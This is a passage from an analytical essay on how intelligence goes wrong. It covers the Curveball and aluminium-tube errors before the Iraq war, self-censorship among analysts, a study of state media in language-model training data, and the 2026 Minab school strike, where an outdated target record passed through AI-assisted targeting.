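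Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Powell and his staff had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but the commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told him about the doubts over Curveball. Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, both said they did not remember anyone warning them that Curveball might be a fabricator. The CIA questioned Curveball in March 2004 and concluded that he had made up his story. Travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed twelve people at a biological weapons site.

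Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to support him. One took back his account after the war. Another was linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and the DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002. But it did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember that the warning existed. By July they were using the report again, and it contributed to the NIE and Powell's speech. The agencies have since tightened their rules on recording sources.

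Confidence in Curveball also affected judgments about subjects he had not reported on. An analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times said of the chemical warfare (CW) and biological warfare (BW) assessments, "Much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence."

### Analysis: what the aluminium tubes were for

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy called 7075-T6, and they later obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. Such tubes could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, or as the bodies of 81-millimetre rockets. The CIA and the DIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

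The tubes closely fitted the rocket explanation. In 1996 Iraq had declared to international inspectors a rocket, the Nasser 81, whose tubes had the same dimensions and alloy. The Department of Energy published details of those tubes in August 2001. But the two main rocket analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, did not know the dimensions and said they had never received the Energy Department's reports. Without the most relevant document, they judged that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. CIA analysts took this as expert support for their view and became more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges.

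The CIA also declined to collect evidence that could have tested its view. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's exact specifications. In early September 2002 the agency rejected the idea because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Evidence that would have favoured rockets therefore stayed out of the files.

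Analysts called Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets a cover story, and so treated it as evidence for the opposite conclusion. But Iraq would have said the same whether or not the tubes were for rockets, so the likelihood ratio of its statement was about 1. CIA analysts made a similar mistake about the mobile plants when they argued in a memorandum that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". A search is more likely to fail if there is nothing to find, so each failure should have lowered the odds that the plants existed, at least a little.

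The evidence on the tubes was mixed. Every agency agreed that they could work in centrifuges. Iraq had also asked for stricter manufacturing tolerances than its earlier rockets needed. The Iraq Survey Group later attributed this partly to engineers who wanted to look effective or feared being held responsible for rejected tubes and components. Even the Department of Energy believed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Still, the WMD Commission concluded that a fair reading of the facts available in 2002 should have favoured the view that the tubes were for rockets.

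### Delivery: how caveats disappeared

The agencies' language about biological weapons became more certain while Curveball remained their main source. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In October 2001 CIA weapons analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. By late September 2002 Tenet was telling senators that "we know" Iraq could make such agents in mobile units, and a few days later the NIE stated with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

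The NIE also described its evidence in terms that hid how narrow it was. It attributed the judgment on mobile plants to multiple sources, although one man had supplied about 100 reports and each of the others had supplied one. It called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible. Its claim that Saddam Hussein was "personally interested" in the tubes came from a single report by a foreign service, and two CIA officers who had been at the meeting in question remembered the exchange differently.

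The full NIE at least recorded the State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme and the Energy Department's on the tubes. The public received an unclassified white paper that, as Warner notes, lost much of the NIE's nuance. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that most of the NIE's major judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting".

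The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning, left even less room for doubt. The WMD Commission criticised its attention-grabbing headlines and found that repeated articles on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they all drew on one source. A president who treated each of those articles as new evidence would have counted the same source's likelihood ratio more than once.

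### Stovepiping and the Pentagon's policy office

Analysts made serious mistakes in this process, but they did stand between the raw reports and the policymakers. Stovepiping bypasses them by sending raw reports directly to policymakers, without the context or checks that analysts would add. People also use the word for agencies that pass information up their own hierarchy but not across to other agencies, which is a fair description of how the CIA handled the doubts about Curveball.

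Accusations of stovepiping over Iraq mostly concern the office of Douglas Feith, then the under secretary of defense for policy. Two units there worked on intelligence about Iraq: the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group, and the Office of Special Plans, which existed from September 2002 to June 2003. Popular accounts often call both units the Office of Special Plans.

The official findings on Feith's office mainly concern alleged links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The CIA had concluded that the two had probably been in contact during the 1990s but had no established formal relationship. In August 2002 Feith's staff briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, accusing the CIA of consistently underestimating cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaeda. In September they briefed senior advisers to the vice-president and the national security adviser, two days before the CIA finished its own assessment.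 One staff member had written that people should read an earlier CIA paper "for content only" and ignore the CIA's interpretation. That advice describes stovepiping, which keeps the reports but discards the analysts' judgment of what they mean.

The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in February 2007 that Feith's office had "developed, produced, and then disseminated alternative intelligence assessments" to senior decision-makers, including some conclusions that conflicted with the agencies' consensus. The inspector general called this inappropriate but not illegal. Feith replied that his staff had been criticising the consensus, which necessarily meant departing from it, and that he had presented their criticism without endorsing its substance.

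Feith's reply has some merit, because a second team that challenges the first can be a useful safeguard. But a team that looks only for links will find some, however weak. Michael Hayden, who had run the National Security Agency before the war, made this point at a Senate hearing in 2006. He said he had "three great kids", but that if someone told him to find everything bad they had done, he could build "a pretty good dossier" that would be misleading.

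Stovepiping explains little of what the NIE got wrong about weapons. Curveball's reports and the intelligence on the tubes went through ordinary channels, and analysts at several agencies studied them. The WMD Commission found that the two sources linked to the Iraqi National Congress, whom critics often blame for the failure, had a "negligible" impact on the overall assessments.

### The dispute over causes

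The official inquiries had considerably different remits, but people who ask whether politics or honest error caused the failure often cite them as though they had all examined the same question.

| Inquiry | What it examined | What it did not or could not examine |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence Committee, July 2004 | The quality of the intelligence, whether the judgments were reasonable, and whether anyone had pressed analysts to change them | Whether the intelligence supported officials' public statements, which it left to a second phase; the President's Daily Briefs, which the White House refused to supply |
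| WMD Commission, March 2005 | Why the pre-war assessments differed from what the Iraq Survey Group found | How policymakers used the intelligence |
| Pentagon inspector general, February 2007 | The pre-war activities of Feith's office | How the intelligence agencies reached their judgments on weapons |
| Senate Intelligence Committee, final reports, June 2008 | Whether the intelligence supported officials' speeches, and the work of two Pentagon offices | Why the agencies' judgments were wrong, which the 2004 report had covered |

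The Senate investigators had to deal with input selection themselves. According to the introduction to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the agencies first supplied about 15,000 pages of their assessments and the reporting behind them. When committee staff found some assessments unsupported, they asked for more supporting material. They did not ask for intelligence that contradicted the agencies' conclusions until late October 2003, more than four months after the first delivery. The agencies supplied it a month later, and in the meantime they had found another six volumes of supporting material.

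Neither the 2004 Senate report nor the WMD Commission found evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments on weapons, although several Democratic senators thought the committee had not explored the question enough. Analysts told the commission without exception that political pressure had not altered their conclusions. Other evidence also points away from political pressure. Many foreign intelligence services believed that Iraq had such weapons, and U.S. agencies began raising their biological estimates because of Curveball in early 2000, a year before Bush took office. Tenet later wrote, in a passage that Warner quotes, that the NIE's judgments were consistent with those the agencies had given the Clinton administration. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), put more weight on analysts' assumptions than on politics. He argued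 that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but might not have led them to the right answer.

Pillar accepts that direct pressure is rare. He argues that analysts know what policymakers want without being told, and that intelligence questions are often so uncertain that a slight preference can change the answer. Managers ask tougher questions about drafts that will annoy policymakers than about drafts that will please them, and analysts may respond by softening their judgments or dropping a subject. Pillar thinks awareness of policy was almost certainly one reason the agencies did not explore other explanations for Saddam's behaviour. One piece of evidence for such an atmosphere is that a CIA official, warned about Curveball shortly before Powell's speech, wrote back that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said".

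Interviews about pressure are a poor test of Pillar's argument, because people cannot report an influence they did not notice. But he concedes that very few cases can be proved, since nobody can show what a service would have concluded under a different government. The al-Qaeda question offers a partial test, and the result is mixed. The administration pushed hardest there, yet the CIA kept to its cautious view. Pillar answers that those disputes left intelligence officers less willing to raise doubts about weapons.

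The limits on the inquiries also affect their recommendations. The WMD Commission advised policymakers to push the agencies harder, sometimes to the point of discomfort. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, objected that the commission had examined only the agencies, so it could not know whether they needed more pushing or had already had too much from the White House.

Warner adds that opponents of a policy can also use intelligence to their advantage. He suggests that some critics of the war may have wanted the NIE so they could point to gaps between it and the president's case. His evidence is circumstantial: the request came late, similar papers already existed, and Democratic senators quickly released passages that seemed to contradict Bush. But members of Congress about to vote on a war also had an obvious legitimate reason to ask for an up-to-date assessment.

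For the weapons judgments, the evidence points more to analysts' assumptions and weak checking than to policymakers' preferences, mainly because the errors began so early. Those preferences probably had more effect on the volume of reporting about al-Qaeda and on which claims reached the public. In 2008 the Senate committee concluded that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's specific claims about Iraq's weapons, Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

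### Analysis: what an AI system could have caught

None of these inquiries considered AI, so any answer to this question is an inference from the records they published. Suppose that in October 2002 the agencies had asked a capable language model to check the draft NIE, and had given it their earlier papers on Iraq and the reports they had circulated to one another.

An AI system could have caught the changes in wording most easily. Comparing the papers from 2000 to 2002 would have shown a suggestion from "a single source" becoming the NIE's statement that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and comparing the NIE with the white paper would have shown which qualifications had been dropped. The system could also have found the Energy Department's description of the Nasser 81 tubes, which the Army's rocket analysts did not have, and matched it to the tubes Iraq was buying. But it would have had to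 search both agencies' files, because a system that worked only from the Army's files would have repeated the Army's mistake.

The system could have detected other errors only under certain conditions. If Curveball's reports had all carried the same source label, it could have counted them as one source. Source labels could also have let it match the DIA's fabrication warning to the report it concerned. Without them, it might well have treated Curveball's reports as separate confirmations. It could have noticed that the wall in the satellite images contradicted his account, but the analysts noticed this too and attributed the wall to Iraqi deception. A model given a decade of papers on such deception could easily have offered the same explanation.

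The remaining selections would still have limited the information available to the system. It could have pointed out that nobody had the Medusa's specifications, but not supplied them. The lunchtime warning about Curveball was not in any report the agencies circulated. Descriptions of satellite photographs would not have shown that the number of photographs had doubled, unless someone had included the collection schedule. If collectors never pursued an Iraqi who would have told them the weapons were gone, the system would have had no such report to find.

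## Reports softened or withheld before anyone selects them

Collectors never pursued the Iraqi, so there was no report for anyone to choose or discard. An analyst who has the evidence can leave the same gap by deciding it is safer not to write it up. Suppose an analyst in the invented ministry learns about the harvest leave, knows that the minister expects an attack, and remembers that the last colleague who doubted it was moved to fisheries. The analyst might write that "some units may be below strength", wait another week for confirmation, or turn to a less awkward subject. Each choice has an innocent explanation, and nobody has given an order or deleted anything.

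This is harder to repair than the officials' choice of twelve reports, because the other forty-eight were still in the files. Take the earlier example of twenty pieces of evidence, ten for a claim and ten against. Suppose everyone with supporting evidence reports it, but six of the ten people with opposing evidence do not. The file then holds ten reports for the claim and four against. A reader who starts at 0.5 and reads the whole file reaches 0.92, the same figure as the naive reader of the hand-picked set. Drawing reports from the file at random would not help, nor would using an AI system that could search all of it.

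Analysts may soften reports to protect their influence as well as out of fear. An analyst who shares the minister's aims and has a secure job may still do so, because a minister who suspects her of sympathy for the neighbour will discount her advice on everything else.

### Why subordinates report what the boss already thinks

The economist Canice Prendergast showed that people can have a reason to conform even when the boss wants the truth. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traces the problem to the way organisations reward effort when they cannot measure results. In outline, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* summarises the model, it works like this:

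1. A boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the number of tanks at the border, and already has a rough idea of it.
2. An employee can produce a better estimate, but only by working hard.
3. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so the boss can check the employee's figure only against the boss's own.
4. The boss therefore pays more when the two figures are close. This does encourage effort, since both figures depend on the truth and careful work tends to bring the employee's closer to it.
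5. The same payment also rewards finding out what the boss thinks. An employee who has picked up a hint does best by moving the reported figure towards the boss's.

An invented example shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose an analyst's count of tanks is typically off by 10 and the minister's own estimate by 20, with independent errors. The analyst counts 100 tanks, then hears from an aide that the minister believes there are 160. The aide's account of the minister's view is typically off by 10. If the analyst weights each figure by its accuracy, the best estimate of the real number is 110. The best estimate of the minister's figure is 150, so an analyst who is rewarded for agreeing with the minister does best to report 150.

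A minister who understood the incentive could not correct for it, because the minister does not know what the aide said. Even if the minister knew the exact formula, the report would reduce the minister's typical error only from 20 to about 19, whereas an honest count would have reduced it to about 9. If the minister announced the figure of 160 publicly, the analyst would do best to repeat it, and the minister would learn nothing.

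Prendergast concludes that an organisation may do better to give up performance pay to keep its employees honest, and that the pressure to conform tends to centralise decisions. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that this trade-off is avoidable, because a suitably designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reporting. That result may not help an intelligence service much, since managers reward analysts mostly with promotions, postings and access, which they do not hand out by formula.

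A different criticism, from Overcoming Bias, is that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain, while a sensible boss in the model hides his until the employee has reported. One explanation the post offers is that most bosses have bosses too. A manager whose staff disagree with him looks incompetent to the people above, so he has a reason to tell his staff what he thinks. Pressure to agree can then pass down through an agency without anyone at the top asking for it.

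### Central Command and the war against Islamic State

In July 2015, fifty intelligence analysts at US Central Command, the military headquarters running the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, signed a complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general. They alleged that senior officers were rewriting some reports to make the war look more successful and suppressing others.

A congressional report in August 2016 supported much of the complaint. It found "widespread dissatisfaction" among the analysts, and it found that the products senior leaders approved were typically more positive than the facts warranted and consistently more positive than other intelligence agencies' work. As an example of the command's optimism, the report cited an official who had said publicly that a major assault to retake Mosul could begin as early as April or May 2015; the assault began in October 2016.

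In February 2017, the inspector general finished a separate investigation into whether the command's senior leaders had intentionally altered, delayed or suppressed intelligence from mid-2014 to mid-2015. It found the allegations "largely unsubstantiated".

Both findings can be right, because the congressional report compared the tone of the products with events and with other agencies' assessments, while the inspector general's conclusion was about intent. A headquarters can produce overly optimistic assessments without anyone meaning to deceive if its managers question gloomy drafts harder than hopeful ones, as Pillar says managers do. But neither investigation proved that this happened. The command's leaders may have sincerely been too optimistic, or may have relied on information from their own operations that other agencies lacked. The case is also an imperfect example of self-censorship,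 because the analysts accused their superiors of changing what they had written, and fifty people spoke up by signing a complaint.

The cause of the optimism in Central Command's approved products makes little difference to anyone who later searches the files. An AI system that worked only from those products would have repeated that optimism, but one that also had the other agencies' assessments could have shown that they disagreed with Central Command's.

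### American intelligence in 2025 and 2026

The evidence that analysts are afraid to write is more direct for the second Trump administration, though much of it comes from unnamed officials or the administration's critics. One critic, the former CIA analyst Julia Curlee, worked on the National Security Council under both Biden and Trump and says the Trump White House fired her in 2025 for being transgender.

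Curlee (2026) recounts in *What They Want to Hear* that in January 2025 she passed on a White House request to find out whether Venezuela's government had directed Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang, to invade the United States. The wording closely matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law last invoked to intern foreign nationals during the Second World War. The request went to the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who combine the views of the US intelligence agencies. They concluded that the gang had not entered the country at the direction of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a finding that undercut the administration's case in court.

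Curlee writes that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding, and that the chair refused. In May 2025 Gabbard fired the acting chair and another senior analyst. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, confirms that at least two of the people fired had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela.

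The administration said it took such actions to end politicisation, the distortion of intelligence, or of its use, to serve a political aim. When Gabbard revoked 37 security clearances in August 2025, she accused their holders of "politicization or weaponization of intelligence". The CIA later retracted or revised 19 reports that an outside advisory board had flagged. According to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, the agency called this a correction to remove bias and restore objectivity. Curlee says the reports covered subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism and women's reproductive health, and that CIA director John Ratcliffe gave no evidence that they had failed to meet the standards.

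Analysts can be biased, and a government has to be able to correct them. Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe found real problems in the agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, including a rushed timetable and the use of the Steele dossier over senior analysts' objections, but she adds that a bipartisan Senate committee had judged the assessment sound. The effect on the analysts who remain depends less on whether each accusation of bias was fair than on which conclusions lead to accusations. If analysts are accused only when their conclusions are unwelcome, they will learn to avoid those conclusions, whatever reason the administration gives.

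Two surveys suggest that some analysts have drawn this lesson. The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity asks staff every year about political influence on their work. The Atlantic reported in July 2026, in a passage quoted by Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026), that the number of employees worried about such influence had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. The survey is voluntary and its results are not public, and The Atlantic could not establish how many people answered. Worried employees may have been more eager than others to respond, or more afraid to. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, told Reuters that a second survey, required by law, showed that the workforce began in 2025 to "feel very real political pressure". His committee plans to investigate whether analysts have censored themselves.

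*US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), a Reuters investigation published on 3 November, gives the most specific account. Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The officials did not say which topics the analysts were avoiding, which makes the claim hard to check and would also prevent a reader of the files from allowing for what was left out.

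Banco and Landay also found that agencies were sharing less information with each other. The CIA, which the NIC had relied on heavily for analysis of Iran and Russia, stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, although one official told Banco and Landay that it had recently resumed work on some. Congress briefly stopped receiving reports from Gabbard's office after the US attacked Iran in June 2025 and again after US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Some of this had improved by November. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and her successor, Jay Clayton, resumed briefings to Congress on election threats.

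The agencies dispute parts of this account. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in providing assessments through the NIC, and an official in the director's office said the council's output had stayed close to "historic trendlines". Yet five current and former officials said that none of the assessments the council had produced since the CIA stepped back had focused on the war with Iran. Total output can stay normal even when a subject is missing, because analysts who avoid one risky topic can write more about safe ones. An AI system that searched the council's files for an agreed view of that war would find no such assessment and would have to rely on older papers or reports from individual agencies.

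Curlee told Reuters that "analysts still do the work" but that the White House has made them irrelevant. She is describing leaders who reject the sound analysis they receive, which is a different failure from self-censorship and suggests that self-censorship is far from complete. In her article, she puts more weight on silence, arguing that the damage from retaliation lies partly in "warnings never delivered", which nobody can count from the files.

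### State media in the training data of language models

A secret report usually reaches an AI system through retrieval, so an analyst who softens or withholds one out of fear mainly affects what the system can retrieve. A government that controls its country's media can also affect what a model learns in training. Waight, Yang and colleagues examined this in six connected studies, five of them on China, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

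The researchers first collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government-written scripts and 198,872 state-curated articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched nearly 190 million Chinese-language web pages in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models, for long sequences of words that also appeared in these articles.

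More than 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the total. A similar text search for Chinese Wikipedia articles produced only a twelfth as many matches. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from about 3% to 24% depending on the keyword, while pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The rest repeated the state's wording elsewhere on the internet, so a developer who blocked official websites would have removed little of it.

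CulturaX is open, but companies don't disclose exactly what they train commercial models on. To test those models, Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material and asked for the rest. The models closely reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. This suggests that their training data probably included the state's text.

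None of this proves that the text changes a model's answers. For that, Waight and colleagues ran an experiment on Llama 2 13b, a small model with openly available weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and very little Chinese in its original training data. They gave separate copies of the model additional pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text, on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

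- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that did not match the state material

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that China was a democratic country.

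This experiment provides the study's causal evidence. The scripted articles had more effect than state-controlled articles on the same topics, so neither the Chinese language nor the subject matter can explain the whole change. The experiment shows less about commercial models because the small model was trained on the Chinese material last, and the last material tends to influence a model most. A company normally mixes such text into a far larger collection. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1, but say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

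For commercial models, the researchers compared languages instead. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers to hide which language each came from, and had nine research assistants choose the one more favourable to China. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, no better than chance. The pattern also held for GPT-4o and two Claude models, and for questions that real users had asked. In those tests, however, a language model chose the more favourable answer, and GPT-4o and Claude Opus judged their own answers as well as those of other models. The larger model in each family showed a bigger difference than the smaller one.

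These comparisons show that the language of the question changes the answer, but they cannot establish why. Chinese-language writing might be more favorable to China than English-language writing even without state control.

In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one government would have the most influence over text in that language. They asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about those countries' politics, each in the national language and in English. The less free a country's press, according to an index by Reporters Without Borders, the more the answers in its language tended to favour its government compared with the answers in English.

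This result is purely correlational, as the researchers say. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and part of the pattern may come from countries with a free press, where competition between news outlets can produce more negative coverage. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which is evidence against the idea that those languages generally produce favourable answers. Waight and colleagues argue that no single study is conclusive, but that state control of the media best explains the six studies together. The main tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but the team repeated three of the six studies on the newest models available at publication.

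### When a government consults a model trained on its own record

A ruler who suspects that his subordinates are flattering him might reasonably consult a language model, which has no career to protect, but its answer may repeat his own government's message while appearing to come from an outside source. This can happen if the model was trained on text the government wrote and on a public record in which critics had learned to keep quiet. Waight and colleagues did not test how officials use models. They worry mainly that models can make state rhetoric seem like objective information to ordinary readers.

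The same probability theory applies here as to the ministry's twelve reports. Suppose an official asks a model whether a farm programme has worked. Because the state press praised the programme from the start, the model gives a favourable answer with probability 0.9 if the programme worked and 0.8 if it failed. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, so a favourable answer should raise the official's estimate of the probability that the programme worked from 0.5 to only 0.53. If the official mistakes the model for an independent expert who is four times as likely to give a favourable verdict when a programme has worked as when it has failed, the estimate rises to 0.8.

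An official in Beijing would also probably ask in Chinese, the language in which Waight and colleagues found the strongest effect, and might well use a Chinese model. When the researchers compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of their questions. That gap could reflect direct regulation of DeepSeek as well as the model's training data.

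Governments do have other information, such as tax records and private polls. The department that wrote the scripts knows what they said, but an official in another ministry, or one who takes office ten years later, may not. Asking the same question in a second language is an easy partial check, since a large difference between the answers is a warning. Similar answers don't rule out the state's influence, because the scripted articles in the Llama experiment also affected answers in English. A company could also remove the difference between languages, for instance by automatically translating every question out of the user's view, without removing that influence from the model.

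## Past judgements stored as data: the Minab strike and feedback loops

A government that consults a language model trained on its own newspapers may mistake its own past statements for an outside opinion. The same thing can happen with a one-word database entry. Suppose that in 2016 an officer in the invented ministry studies a photograph of a building near the border, sees soldiers at the door and types "barracks" into a database. The word is the officer's conclusion, but it sits beside the building's measured coordinates and looks like the same kind of fact. When a colleague asks an AI system ten years later for military sites near the border, the system lists the building and cites the entry. The answer matches the entry, but the photograph, its date and any doubts the officer had are in another file, if they still exist.

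Labels like this one also go out of date. Suppose 99% of the labels in a database are right when officers enter them, and one building in 200 changes its use each year. If nobody updates the database, only about 94% of the labels are right after ten years. In a list of 1,000 buildings, the number of wrong labels rises from 10 to about 58.

Reviewing the list helps only if someone looks at the buildings again. An officer who confirms that a building is a barracks because the database lists it as one has only copied the first officer's report, and several such confirmations can make the entry look well supported.

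### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south-east. The school shared a walled compound with an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Teachers had heard that the war had begun and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children.

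The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security, a law and policy site, identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no country in the war except the United States is known to operate. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The US government has not formally accepted that finding. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, while President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

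Counts of the dead range from 156 to 168. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and puts the total at between 157 and 168. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that a United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media's figure of 168 was probably the total, although some Western reports describe it as children alone, because Minab's prosecutor treated it as the total when he lowered it to 156 in April. His count includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus.

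The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what follows comes from unnamed officials. For several of the original news reports, this section relies on other outlets' accounts.

### What the target record said

US military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Just Security attributes the error to outdated target coding by the DIA, the Pentagon agency that had circulated Curveball's reports. The classification had once been correct. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The public reports don't give the entry's date, but its description of the site was about ten years out of date.

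A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years before the strike, but that word did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staff. The people who prepared targets did not know about it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the two central failures as a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data. One of CNN's sources, possibly describing the same lapse, said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site but that the findings never reached the target database.

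Senator Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the site "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns in 2019 (Kaine, 2026). If that is right, the record may have looked more reliable in 2026 than in 2019 because it had passed more reviews. Kaine asked how analysts can report such concerns and what happens to a target once someone has raised one, but no public answer has appeared.

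CNN reported on 7 July that users of the Pentagon's target-development platform saw automatic warnings when intelligence was out of date and, according to Common Dreams, "needed to be re-vetted". Harici, a Turkish news site, adds that a target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency", because the commanders were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

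A warning that appears on many entries is easy to dismiss. If most of the records on Iran were old, the messages would have done little to help a commander identify which ones were wrong. But they included an instruction to look again, and comparing a recent photograph with one from 2013 would have shown the fence and the new entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the point that reviewers who had only the outdated information, and did not compare old and new images, had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

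### What Maven did

The target records went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and strike planning on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works in public demonstrations. A user selects a target that the software has detected, compares nearby aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result. Semafor reports that the system reduces hours or days of such work to minutes.

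*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Analysts had prepared many of these targets years earlier, so checking did not have to keep pace with the strikes. But military staff also added hundreds of new locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. If a proper check took one analyst an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 25 analysts a full working week.

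Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the error. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting similarly described a probable intelligence error to The Washington Post (2026). But according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to *Bloomberg* (2026), the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, the Pentagon's internal inquiry blamed old intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI.

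These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Maven recommended the site because the database called it a Guard facility, the software passed on a human mistake, and the people who approved the target trusted the software too much (automation bias). An official could honestly call that human error, and a critic could as honestly call it an AI failure. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, which is compatible with both descriptions. The public evidence doesn't show whether reviewers would have checked the site more carefully if a colleague had proposed it at the old pace.

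The role of language models is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, was embedded in Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows that Claude handled the Minab record.

Critics often cite Maven's accuracy. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, such as poor weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures measure how well it recognises objects in images. The reported mistake at Minab was in a written record, and even software that recognised every object correctly would have repeated it unless someone had set it to compare the record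 with a recent image.

The public evidence shows an outdated record passing through a fast system, not leaders choosing evidence to fit a belief. No source reports that anyone in command wanted the building to be a base or set aside the analyst's note because it was unwelcome, and the commanders who bypassed the warnings reportedly did so to save time. Skipping the checks still biased the target list in one direction. The list contains only places that someone has judged to be military, so rechecking its entries can remove a school but cannot add one. Without those checks, any building that had changed from military to civilian use stayed on the list.

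### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

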